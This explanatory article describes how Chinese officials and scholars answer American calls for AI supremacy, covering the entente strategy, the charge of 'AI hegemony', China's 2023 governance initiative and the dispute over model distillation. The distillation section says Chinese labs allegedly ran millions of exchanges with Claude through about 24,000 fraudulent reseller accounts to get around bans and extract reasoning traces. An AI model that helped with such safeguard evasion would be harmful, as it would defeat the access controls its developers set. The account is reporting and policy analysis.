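# How Chinese Officials and Scholars Have Responded to Western Calls for AI Supremacy

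## What did American AI leaders call for, and who speaks for China in reply?

Since 2024 the heads of several American AI companies have argued that the United States and its allies must gain and hold a decisive lead over China in artificial intelligence. They want AI supremacy, a lead large enough to give one country or coalition lasting military, economic or political superiority. The US government adopted this language in 2025. *The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, traces it from President Trump's order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to Vice President JD Vance's speech at the Paris AI summit that February, and the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for global dominance. Chinese officials call this "AI hegemony", meaning that the United States uses its control of chips, models and rules to keep other countries behind. Beijing has also published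 its own proposals for governing AI, and Chinese scholars have written about why Americans make these arguments.

The American texts repeatedly refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finds "AGI" imprecise and overhyped and writes "powerful AI" instead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, reads more like "general-purpose AI". An official in Beijing who endorses 通用人工智能 may be thinking only of a tool that many industries can use, not a machine more intelligent than humans.

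### The entente strategy

In October 2024, Amodei set out the fullest plan for using an AI lead in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long and mostly hopeful essay on what AI could do for medicine, poverty and government. He is less hopeful about government because he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy as he expects it to favour health, and he thinks it will give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance. He calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". He argues that democracies must therefore set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries.

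He calls his answer an "entente strategy", a name that recalls the alliance of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War, and he credits a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, with roughly the same idea. It goes like this:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply chain for AI and scales up fast.
2. The coalition blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
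3. With the resulting advantage, which may be only temporary, it builds "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
4. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to a widening circle of countries, which in exchange support its strategy of promoting democracy. This is the carrot, and he compares it to Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower-era programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.
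5. As more countries join, the worst adversaries grow isolated, until they do better by taking the same bargain. They give up competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid a fight with a stronger foe.

If the strategy works, Amodei thinks the democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He calls this an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He describes the strategy as his "current guess" and says it would be very difficult to achieve.

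Amodei's ideas about information are probably harder for Beijing to accept than his steps on chips, which get most of the attention. He suggests that democracies with better AI could win "the information war" and supply channels of information that autocracies lack the technical ability to block. He imagines dissidents everywhere carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević. He expects a long fight and a gradual shift towards democracy, but a Communist Party official could still fairly read the passage as a plan to end the Party's rule.

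The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy as contrary to America's own security interests. He writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and RAND call it the entente, while others in American and allied circles privately say "hegemony" or "crush China". This account is second-hand and is not evidence of what Amodei himself intends. But if Tegmark is right, some Americans were already privately using "hegemony", the word Chinese officials use as an accusation.

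### The other calls, from June 2024 to January 2025

Four months before Amodei, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a starker case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays he released on 4 June 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, compares the first country to build superintelligence with the American-led coalition that fought Iraq in 1991, whose lead of twenty or thirty years in military technology decided the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because automated researchers would do decades of weapons development in a few years. He thinks such a lead could even defeat a nuclear deterrent.

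Aschenbrenner fears that AI could make repression permanent. Past dictators had to worry about coups and revolts, but one whose soldiers and police were obedient robots would not. He also wants the lead for safety. A two-year lead would let democracies slow down at a dangerous moment and check that they still control their systems. With only two months, they would race straight through. He considers an early treaty fanciful, since either side could gain so much by breaking it. Once America is clearly winning, though, he would offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for nonproliferation and safety rules. Amodei's coalition would go on promoting democracy, but Aschenbrenner would leave the Party in charge at home, which seems at odds with his own warning about dictators who can never be removed.

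In *Who will control the future of AI?*, published in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman argued that the world must choose between a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". He warned that authoritarian rulers would hoard the benefits of AI, spy on their citizens and build cyberweapons. He asked for better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. That week he told Axios (2024) that he did not see the seriousness the matter warranted. The op-ed is milder than its reputation in that it also says the United States will need to engage with China and keep up a dialogue to set norms. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian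 AI’*, listed the four requests for Fortune but left out this point, which made Altman's position look harder than it was.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America must win the AI war". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and works for the Pentagon. The letter behind the advertisement, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*, is mostly about budgets. Wang claims that Beijing outspends Washington about tenfold on putting AI to use, and that roughly 90% of the federal money goes to algorithms, while the leading companies spend most of theirs on computing power and data. He also wants cheap energy, federal agencies ready for AI by 2027, and tests for the most advanced models. He does not describe AI-enabled repression or propose any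 offer to China at any stage. When Albergotti (2025) asked him about safety, in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, he said that standards were needed to avoid major harms, but added: "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

A market shock prompted the last of these texts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that in some respects came close to the best American ones at lower cost, and shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell by about 17%. The United States was already limiting sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China through export controls, which the Biden administration had greatly expanded in October 2022 and updated a year later. DeepSeek's success despite these controls raised doubts about what purpose they served.

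In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published at the end of January 2025, Amodei argued that export controls on chips mattered more than ever. He said cheaper training does not lead companies to spend less, because they put every saving into smarter models. AI that beats nearly all humans at nearly everything would still take millions of chips, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get those chips, he argued, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and their lead might become lasting because AI can help to build better AI. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips did not worry him, because he reasoned that a buyer can hide a billion dollars of trade but hardly a hundred billion. In a footnote,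 he added that the goal is to keep authoritarian countries from military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's benefits to science and medicine.

He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Distillation matters to the dispute because it lets a company with few chips gain some of the ability of a rival's expensive model. Others doubted the export controls themselves. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a Brookings commentary published the same week, suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, since scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently.

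Aschenbrenner, Wang, Altman and Amodei agree that America must stay ahead, but on little else. Aschenbrenner values the lead because it would give time to work on safety, while Wang ranks safety below the lead. Altman wants to talk to China now, Aschenbrenner only after the contest is decided, and Amodei expects China to come to terms once holding out becomes too damaging. They also had business interests at stake. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on his thesis when he published it. Transformer puts that fund at over $1.5 billion and a 2022 Pentagon deal for Wang's company at $249 million. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese rivals, though Amodei denies that export controls are a way to avoid competition. These interests don't show that the arguments are wrong, and Transformer grants that some of the advocates are sincere. Amodei has kept writing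 on the subject, publishing *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and further essays that June and September, and Anthropic published its own paper in May.

### Who speaks for China

Foreign newspapers often attribute the words of a president, an anonymous editor or a nationalist tabloid alike to "China". The China Project, in *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), gives the example of a Guardian headline that said Chinese state media wanted Beijing to plan to take Taiwan by force, based on an editorial in Global Times. The guide sorts such sources using a ranking by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Swaine, then at the Carnegie Endowment, in which a comment's authority depends on its issuer's rank in the Chinese system. 88 Bar, in *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports*, cautions that Miller and Swaine's lists are incomplete and that they had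 foreign policy towards the United States in mind. The ranking therefore suits replies to American rhetoric better than, for example, a dispute among Chinese regulators about chatbots.

Speeches by Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the state, carry the most authority. They set the phrases and priorities that everyone below him repeats, but they are general. When Xi promises to share AI with developing countries, he commits officials to that theme but gives no details about budgets or what the army is building.

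Ministry spokespeople also speak with full authority, usually in reply to a reporter's question. Their statements are the best evidence of what Beijing wants other governments to hear on a given day. If a spokesperson denies that China seeks dominance in AI, the denial is the government's official position, but China's plans, spending and regulations are better evidence of whether it is true.

Articles in the Party's own press vary in authority, even within one publication. An editorial in People's Daily represents the paper and so the Party's Central Committee, which sponsors it. Commentaries signed Ren Zhongping, a pen name, set the official tone on major policies and present the current consensus, as Gan explained in the South China Morning Post. Another pen name, Zhong Sheng, sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre" and is used for commentaries on foreign affairs. Swaine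 first called these pieces "quasi-authoritative" but later downgraded them to the upper end of non-authoritative at best. They still show which case the Party press wants to make abroad. *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym*, from the Lowy Institute, describes how the column attacked American unilateralism in the trade war and courted the developing world. Qiushi, the Central Committee's journal of theory, prints Xi's speeches, which are as authoritative there as anywhere else, alongside signed essays whose weight depends on who wrote them.

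It is easy to read too much into repeated wording in China's official press. The political scientist Clyde Yicheng Wang interviewed people who work in it. His account for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*, describes a rule that every line in an official newspaper should have a source, such as a Xinhua bulletin, an earlier People's Daily article or a leader's speech. Editors sometimes assemble whole articles from such lines. Twenty papers that accuse Washington of hegemony in the same words may therefore all be copying a line chosen at the top.

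Global Times is a commercial paper that belongs to People's Daily and must fund itself. Miller holds that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. Clyde Yicheng Wang partly disagrees, arguing that People's Daily can order it to write on a topic and that the propaganda system uses it to send deliberately vague signals, so an angry editorial may or may not reflect the government's intentions. On either view, nobody can infer policy from the editorial alone. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss thinks it does show nationalist pressure that the government has chosen to permit, and roughly where the limits of acceptable debate lie.

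Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account that the state broadcaster CCTV set up in 2019, during the trade war with the United States. It at first posed as "a female PhD in economics", but that August a deputy director of China Media Group, CCTV's parent, confirmed that it belonged to the broadcaster, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Its owner ranks with People's Daily, but social media is much less restricted than print. An employee of one official outlet told Clyde Yicheng Wang that if the restrictions on the print paper stood at 9 or 10, those on its social media stood at 4 or 5, and managers judge such accounts by their traffic. A cutting post on Yuyuan Tantian about an American executive shows that mockery is allowed and popular, but not that a ministry drafted the post.

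Scholars at university institutes speak for themselves, and their statements commit no one else. Some still matter because Chinese regulators draw on academics, journalists and company researchers who follow debates abroad. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has traced this channel, and *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) also describes it. But the scholars' independence has limits. *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy*, testimony from March 2011 published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, warned that propaganda authorities can coordinate with the policy experts who often talk to foreign media, and advised watching for gaps between what Chinese voices say at home and abroad. The warning is old, but it still suggests giving more weight to what scholars write in Chinese for each other, especially where they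 disagree, than to a message that several of them deliver in English.

Commercial technology media have the least official standing but a very large audience. AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging platform WeChat, each have millions of followers, and the question-and-answer site Zhihu hosts long arguments about AI. These outlets show what Chinese engineers and investors are reading, and an American essay may reach government advisers through them, but their coverage is not evidence of what the government thinks of it. The AI Frontiers study found 13 Chinese articles on *Situational Awareness*, none from a state outlet.

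## What do Chinese officials mean by "AI hegemony"?

The Chinese word for hegemony is 霸权 (*baquan*), roughly the power of an overlord, and Chinese diplomats used it long before the disputes over chips. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, which began the thaw between the two governments, China and the United States agreed that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. Chinese officials use the word to criticise how a country behaves more than how powerful it is, so even the strongest country is not a hegemon if it does not dictate to others. The commerce ministry therefore saw no contradiction in a July 2026 statement that boasted that some Chinese models lead the world and also accused the United States of AI hegemony.

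English translations of the charge vary. In January 2025, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun explained why Washington was restricting chips. In Global Times, *AI is humanity’s common asset* (2025) translated him as saying the aim was to maintain American "supremacy". In China Daily, *China voices opposition to US new export rules* (Mo, 2025) used "hegemony" for the same remark, so American calls for supremacy and Chinese complaints of hegemony may well refer to the same thing.

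Chinese officials don't define the term, but they repeatedly make four complaints when they use it. They say that Washington defines national security so broadly that it covers ordinary commerce, seeks a monopoly on chips and computing power, organizes its allies into exclusive blocs, and denies China and other developing countries the right to develop.

### What set off each statement

Guo had already said most of this on 14 January 2025. The day before, the outgoing Biden administration had published a rule that capped exports of AI chips to most countries, gave America's closest allies unlimited access and kept the existing block on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Guo responded that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy". He accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and sorting countries into tiers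 by how close they were to the United States. His description of the tiers was accurate. He said the real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to scientific progress. He also pointed out that many American technology companies opposed the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

Guo gave a much milder response a month later to a speech by Vice President Vance. Nukta's *China says opposes 'politicizing' technology after Vance's AI warning* reports that Vance, speaking at the Paris summit in February 2025, warned other governments that working with authoritarian regimes on AI meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Guo replied that China takes AI safety seriously, helps developing countries and favours open-source AI. He objected to "drawing lines along ideological difference" and to politicising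 trade, but did not mention hegemony or promise any response. The word does appear in Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025), but it comes from Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, who called hegemony the main barrier to the advancement of AI.

On 5 June 2026, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Western articles on the global AI race. The headline of Beijing News' *全球人工智能竞赛进入“中美争霸”？* (2026) sums up the question as whether the race had become a Chinese-American fight for hegemony, which makes China one of the would-be hegemons. Spokesperson Mao Ning rejected this picture, saying that AI should not be owned by major countries, "still less dominated by contest and rivalry". According to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026), she then cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, the principles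 Xi announced in October 2023, and promoted a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. She accused nobody by name. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) also cites the economist Liu Gang, who said that Chinese and American companies still work together on robotics, open-source software and supply chains, despite the headlines.

The day before Mao spoke, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian responded to a US measure to tighten chip controls (Huang and Xie, 2026, *MOFCOM Responds on US Move to Close So-Called Chip "Regulatory Loopholes"*). The two ministries divide the work this way fairly often. The foreign ministry takes questions about speeches and headlines and usually replies with principles. The commerce ministry speaks for Chinese companies. Because it also runs China's export restrictions, it can make threats that the foreign ministry can only allude to.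 Both of the commerce ministry's 2026 statements on hegemony concerned distillation.

### The distillation dispute

The dispute over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, began before 2026. According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. When DeepSeek released R1, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to do so with better-disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026).

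Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gave far more detail. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread the traffic over large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' questions with those of unrelated customers.

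Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, mostly about coding and the use of software tools, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. It attributes just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the company that had alarmed investors a year earlier. In some exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which is valuable training material. In others, it asked for harmless rewordings of questions about dissidents and Party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid such topics.

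Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation by other companies. Some of the account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details would be hard to invent. Each accused lab could check them against its own records, but outsiders can't verify them because Anthropic published only totals, a description of its methods and one sample prompt that approximates the real ones.

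Anthropic was also defending export controls. It said people had wrongly taken the Chinese labs' progress as proof that the controls do not work, when that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. The Brookings commentary on R1 had credited the efficiency of Chinese engineers, but if Anthropic is right, some of that efficiency came from those models. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique that AI companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objected to rivals doing it by deception. Writing in Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation within a long-running argument about where fraud ends and industry practice begins.

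The US government took up the accusation in April. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill to publish a list of companies that extract American models and authorise sanctions against them. In a memo to federal agencies the next day, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused actors mainly based in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes both steps. Kratsios promised to share information with American companies and coordinate their defences, but he named no Chinese company and cited only information in the government's possession as proof. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing.

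Beijing's first replies, like the memo, offered little evidence. Guo called the claims "utterly groundless" on 24 April and told Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). The Chinese embassy called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Academics made a fuller case in May. In *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argued that Americans were recasting a widely accepted technique as intellectual property theft and a security threat.

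On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model it presented as world-class on several tests. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had probably trained it on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand; Moonshot told a Chinese business newspaper that K3's gains came from original improvements to its architecture (DW, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to theft (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has been on it since 2019.

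The phrase "AI hegemony" came from China's response to those threats, which pointed to specific penalties but had not been carried out. On 27 July, the commerce ministry called the American threats "a typical form of AI hegemony", in the official English given by Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) led with the ministry's warning that it would retaliate.

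The ministry made three arguments in the Chinese text, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026):

- Chinese models appear so soon after American ones, and some are so good, that copying cannot explain them.
- Many American companies have distilled Chinese models themselves.
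- American business does not want sanctions, since nearly 200 start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open-source models, the kind that developers publish for anyone to download and run.

The argument about timing is weak, because if MiniMax could redirect its traffic to a new model within a day, a short gap between releases does not rule out copying. The start-ups' letter is evidence that sanctions would hurt American firms, but it has no bearing on what Moonshot did. CSET's translators also noted that the ministry's position is awkward, because it denies that Chinese companies distil American models while also calling distillation normal in both countries. Both claims can be true, but if distillation is normal, the ministry has less need to deny it. The ministry later relied more on the claim that distillation is normal.

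On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued the most detailed public accusation so far. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the alleged activity involved billions of tokens, or fragments of text, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They went further than Anthropic by writing, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

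The commerce ministry replied the next day at greater length than in July. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) repeats that the allegation of industrial-scale distillation has no basis in fact or law, but most of the statement defends the practice. The ministry argues that distillation is a neutral method by which models learn from one another, and that it can help poorer countries close the gap. It says Washington tied the interests of a few companies to national security by having security agencies issue the advisory. Washington's aim, according to the ministry, was to protect American "technological hegemony" and a "monopoly on computing power" so that only the United States could win.

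The ministry also said that some American AI companies abuse their position by writing broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements. It called these terms 霸王条款, literally "overlord clauses", the everyday Chinese name for one-sided small print. It did not name Anthropic, whose terms fit the description. The argument is clever because the American charge depends on those agreements. If a ban on Chinese users is unfair, getting round it looks less like theft. Still, a company that objects to a contract can decline the service or challenge the terms without creating 24,000 false accounts.

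The charge of double standards has a similar gap. The ministry says American companies disclose in their own research reports that they distil Chinese models heavily, but it cites none of these reports. By the ministry's own account, Chinese developers offer open-source models to everyone, including American firms. So even if American companies do distil them, they are learning from models published for general use, which is different from extracting answers from a model whose maker has refused to sell to you.

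In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) provided better evidence than either government had published. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. The people who wrote these documents had no reason to help Washington. Nine days later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said that better American defences against distillation had partly caused a delay to Z.AI's next flagship model. If so, Z.AI had been relying on access to American models.

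After this, the accusation is hard to dismiss as groundless. The agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, is less well supported. Nobody outside the labs has shown how much of a model like K3 comes from Claude and how much from Moonshot's own engineers, and a company can depend on both. It is also not settled that distillation is illegal. Anthropic's complaint rests on its terms of service and regional restrictions, and no court has yet confirmed that distillation is "theft".

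The two governments kept talking despite the quarrel. On the day of the commerce ministry's September statement, Mao Ning told reporters that China's progress came from self-reliance and that China and the United States, as major AI countries, should cooperate more, according to People's Daily Online's *外交部「中国と米国は共にAI大国、協力を強化すべき」* (2026). Later that month, Xi spent three days in the United States. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, said the visit included a first official dialogue on AI and an agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) also quotes him appealing to Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around the technology.

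### How well does the charge fit American policy?

The complaint about computing power is the most accurate of the four. Washington's aim of holding China back in chips is explicit. Amodei's strategy depends on it, and Anthropic openly supports export controls to help maintain America's lead. The controls have also kept widening. Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan, describes the sequence in an interview for Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Trump's first administration targeted individual companies such as Huawei. Biden's restricted the inputs to advanced AI, and in 2024 it extended the 2022 controls to more software and the fast memory that AI chips need. Trump's second administration wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards.

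Since 19 November 2026, a further rule has limited Chinese companies' use of large numbers of American chips in data centres outside China by requiring licences. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that the interval could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing.

"Monopoly" is too strong a word, however. The American government is trying to control a bottleneck, with partial success and against the wishes of some American companies. It needs Dutch lithography machines and German precision parts to maintain its control over chips, and Chinese suppliers dominate some of the minerals. The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Cai reads K3 as proof that they failed to stop China approaching the frontier, though she notes that Moonshot concedes in its technical report that K3 trails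 the best American models. Nvidia lobbies to keep selling its less advanced chips to China because it fears losing the market to Chinese suppliers.

The answer on national security depends on where one draws the line. The Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and Cai observes that the range of controlled technologies kept growing. American officials can reply that controls on general-purpose technology are hard to keep narrow, since a chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train a system for the army. Anthropic makes a related argument about distillation, warning that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals and that foreign labs could pass the abilities on to military and surveillance agencies. The September advisory is a mixed case, because breaking a company's terms of service is a commercial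 matter, but cybersecurity agencies routinely warn about networks of fake accounts, whoever runs them.

On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of an American-led supply-chain initiative called Pax Silica. The others were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to depend less on any single supplier and to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure", which here include raw materials, ports, energy systems and digital platforms. Because the declaration treats so much commerce as a security matter, it supports the Chinese complaint about overly broad security claims as well as the one about exclusive blocs. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called it an "exclusive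 small circle" that was politicising and blockading the supply chain.

The coalition is rather loose so far. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese account unfriendly to the project, says that the declaration sets out principles and working groups but creates no common list of controlled technology and no binding limits on exports to China. The objection to drawing ideological lines also fits the coalition badly, because it includes Qatar and the Emirates, which are monarchies, and so is not the league of democracies that Amodei proposed or that Vance's speech implied. Mao Ning still raised this objection when a reporter asked about the declaration on 16 November. Her answer, carried in Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), was otherwise mild for a reply to a signed agreement aimed at China, and she did not mention hegemony. The reporter had also asked whether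 the declaration would affect a coming meeting between Xi and Trump, which may explain her restraint.

The charge that the United States denies others the right to develop is partly fair in China's case. The controls deliberately slow Chinese work on the most capable AI, though they do not stop China from using AI or building it by other means. The charge is less accurate for the developing world now than it was in January 2025, when many poorer countries faced caps on chips. According to Cai, Washington now wants to sell its partners the whole American package, from hardware to standards. A government in Africa or South-East Asia might reasonably worry about depending on that package, but that is a different complaint from being denied access.

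Critics of the charge can also point out that Beijing restricts exports itself. On 22 June 2026 the commerce ministry restricted exports to 10 American organisations and took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said the purpose was to safeguard "national security and interests". On 24 July, three days before it accused Washington of AI hegemony, the ministry used nearly the same words to justify restricting exports to 14 European organisations, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Adding 14 EU Entities to the Restricted Namelist* (2026). It presents both steps as retaliation, the first for an American list of "Chinese military companies" and the second for European sanctions over Russia, and the order of events supports this. But retaliation cannot explain July's temporary ban on exports of helium, a gas that chip factories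 need, which China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) justified by the need to secure supplies at home.

China also restricts its own market. Its censors have blocked Google and Facebook for more than a decade, and companies need regulators to approve a chatbot's output before offering it to the Chinese public. Beijing wants to lead in AI too, and a 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese officials know how this looks to poorer countries. At the foreign ministry's briefing on 9 September 2026, a reporter from the state news agency asked Mao Ning to respond to the criticism that China was "pulling up the ladder" behind it. She replied that China had long been building ladders, and her examples included infrastructure and affordable industrial equipment (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s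 Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026).

The Chinese description of American chip policy can still be accurate even though China engages in similar conduct, but that conduct weakens the claim that only Washington practises hegemony. The remaining difference is mainly how far each country's control reaches. The United States can tell a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand which customers may use its chips. China has comparable leverage over rare earths, but not yet over the computing power that the most advanced models need.

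## What do China's 2023 initiative and 2025 action plan propose instead?

Besides the complaint about American "AI hegemony," Beijing made its own proposals in two documents, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. In July 2026 it founded an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to carry out some of these proposals. The initiative, a statement of principles, contradicts the case for an American lead most directly, although it predates the best-known versions of that case.

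### The 2023 initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs grouped it with Xi's earlier initiatives on development, security and civilisation. The full text, which the ministry published as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is about a thousand words long and contains no budget or deadline.

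The day before Xi spoke, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls to cover two processors that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the October 2022 limits. The initiative was more likely aimed at those original limits and the thinking behind them than at the new controls, since officials could hardly have drafted and cleared a text for Xi overnight. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

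Two weeks after Xi's speech, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused mainly on dangers from the most advanced models. China attended and signed the joint declaration, and its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated the initiative's line on equal rights. Aschenbrenner's essays appeared seven months after the summit, and Amodei's nearly a year after it. The initiative seems in places to rebut the entente strategy point by point because Amodei later proposed things Beijing already objected to.

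The central claim is that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or "social system". Chinese officials use "social system" to distinguish socialist from capitalist countries, so the phrase means that one-party rule is no reason for a country to have less capable AI. Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner start from the opposite view, that it matters greatly who has the strongest AI because of what dictators could do with it.

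Beijing does not answer that argument in the initiative. It lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values without defining them, and it asks for privacy protections and an end to biased systems. But the right to AI belongs to countries, which in practice means governments, so that right does little for people whose own government uses AI to watch them.

A clause on sovereignty opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". Amodei hopes to reach people in autocracies through channels their governments cannot block, which the clause would clearly cover. It would probably also cover a service that brought accurate but banned news to Chinese readers, since it opposes interference as well as disinformation. It would apply equally to Chinese influence campaigns abroad.

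China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The last part of the sentence leaves room for groups that include China but not the United States, provided they do not obstruct others. Spokespeople have reused the wording ever since, including in their replies to Vance and to the San Francisco Declaration.

In the same paragraph, the initiative opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". An equal right to develop AI doesn't by itself oblige anyone to sell chips, and Beijing is trying to cover that omission with this clause. Chinese diplomats call sanctions "unilateral" when the UN Security Council has not authorised them. By that standard, American chip controls break the principle, but China's own 2026 export restrictions do too, because the initiative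 makes no exception for retaliation.

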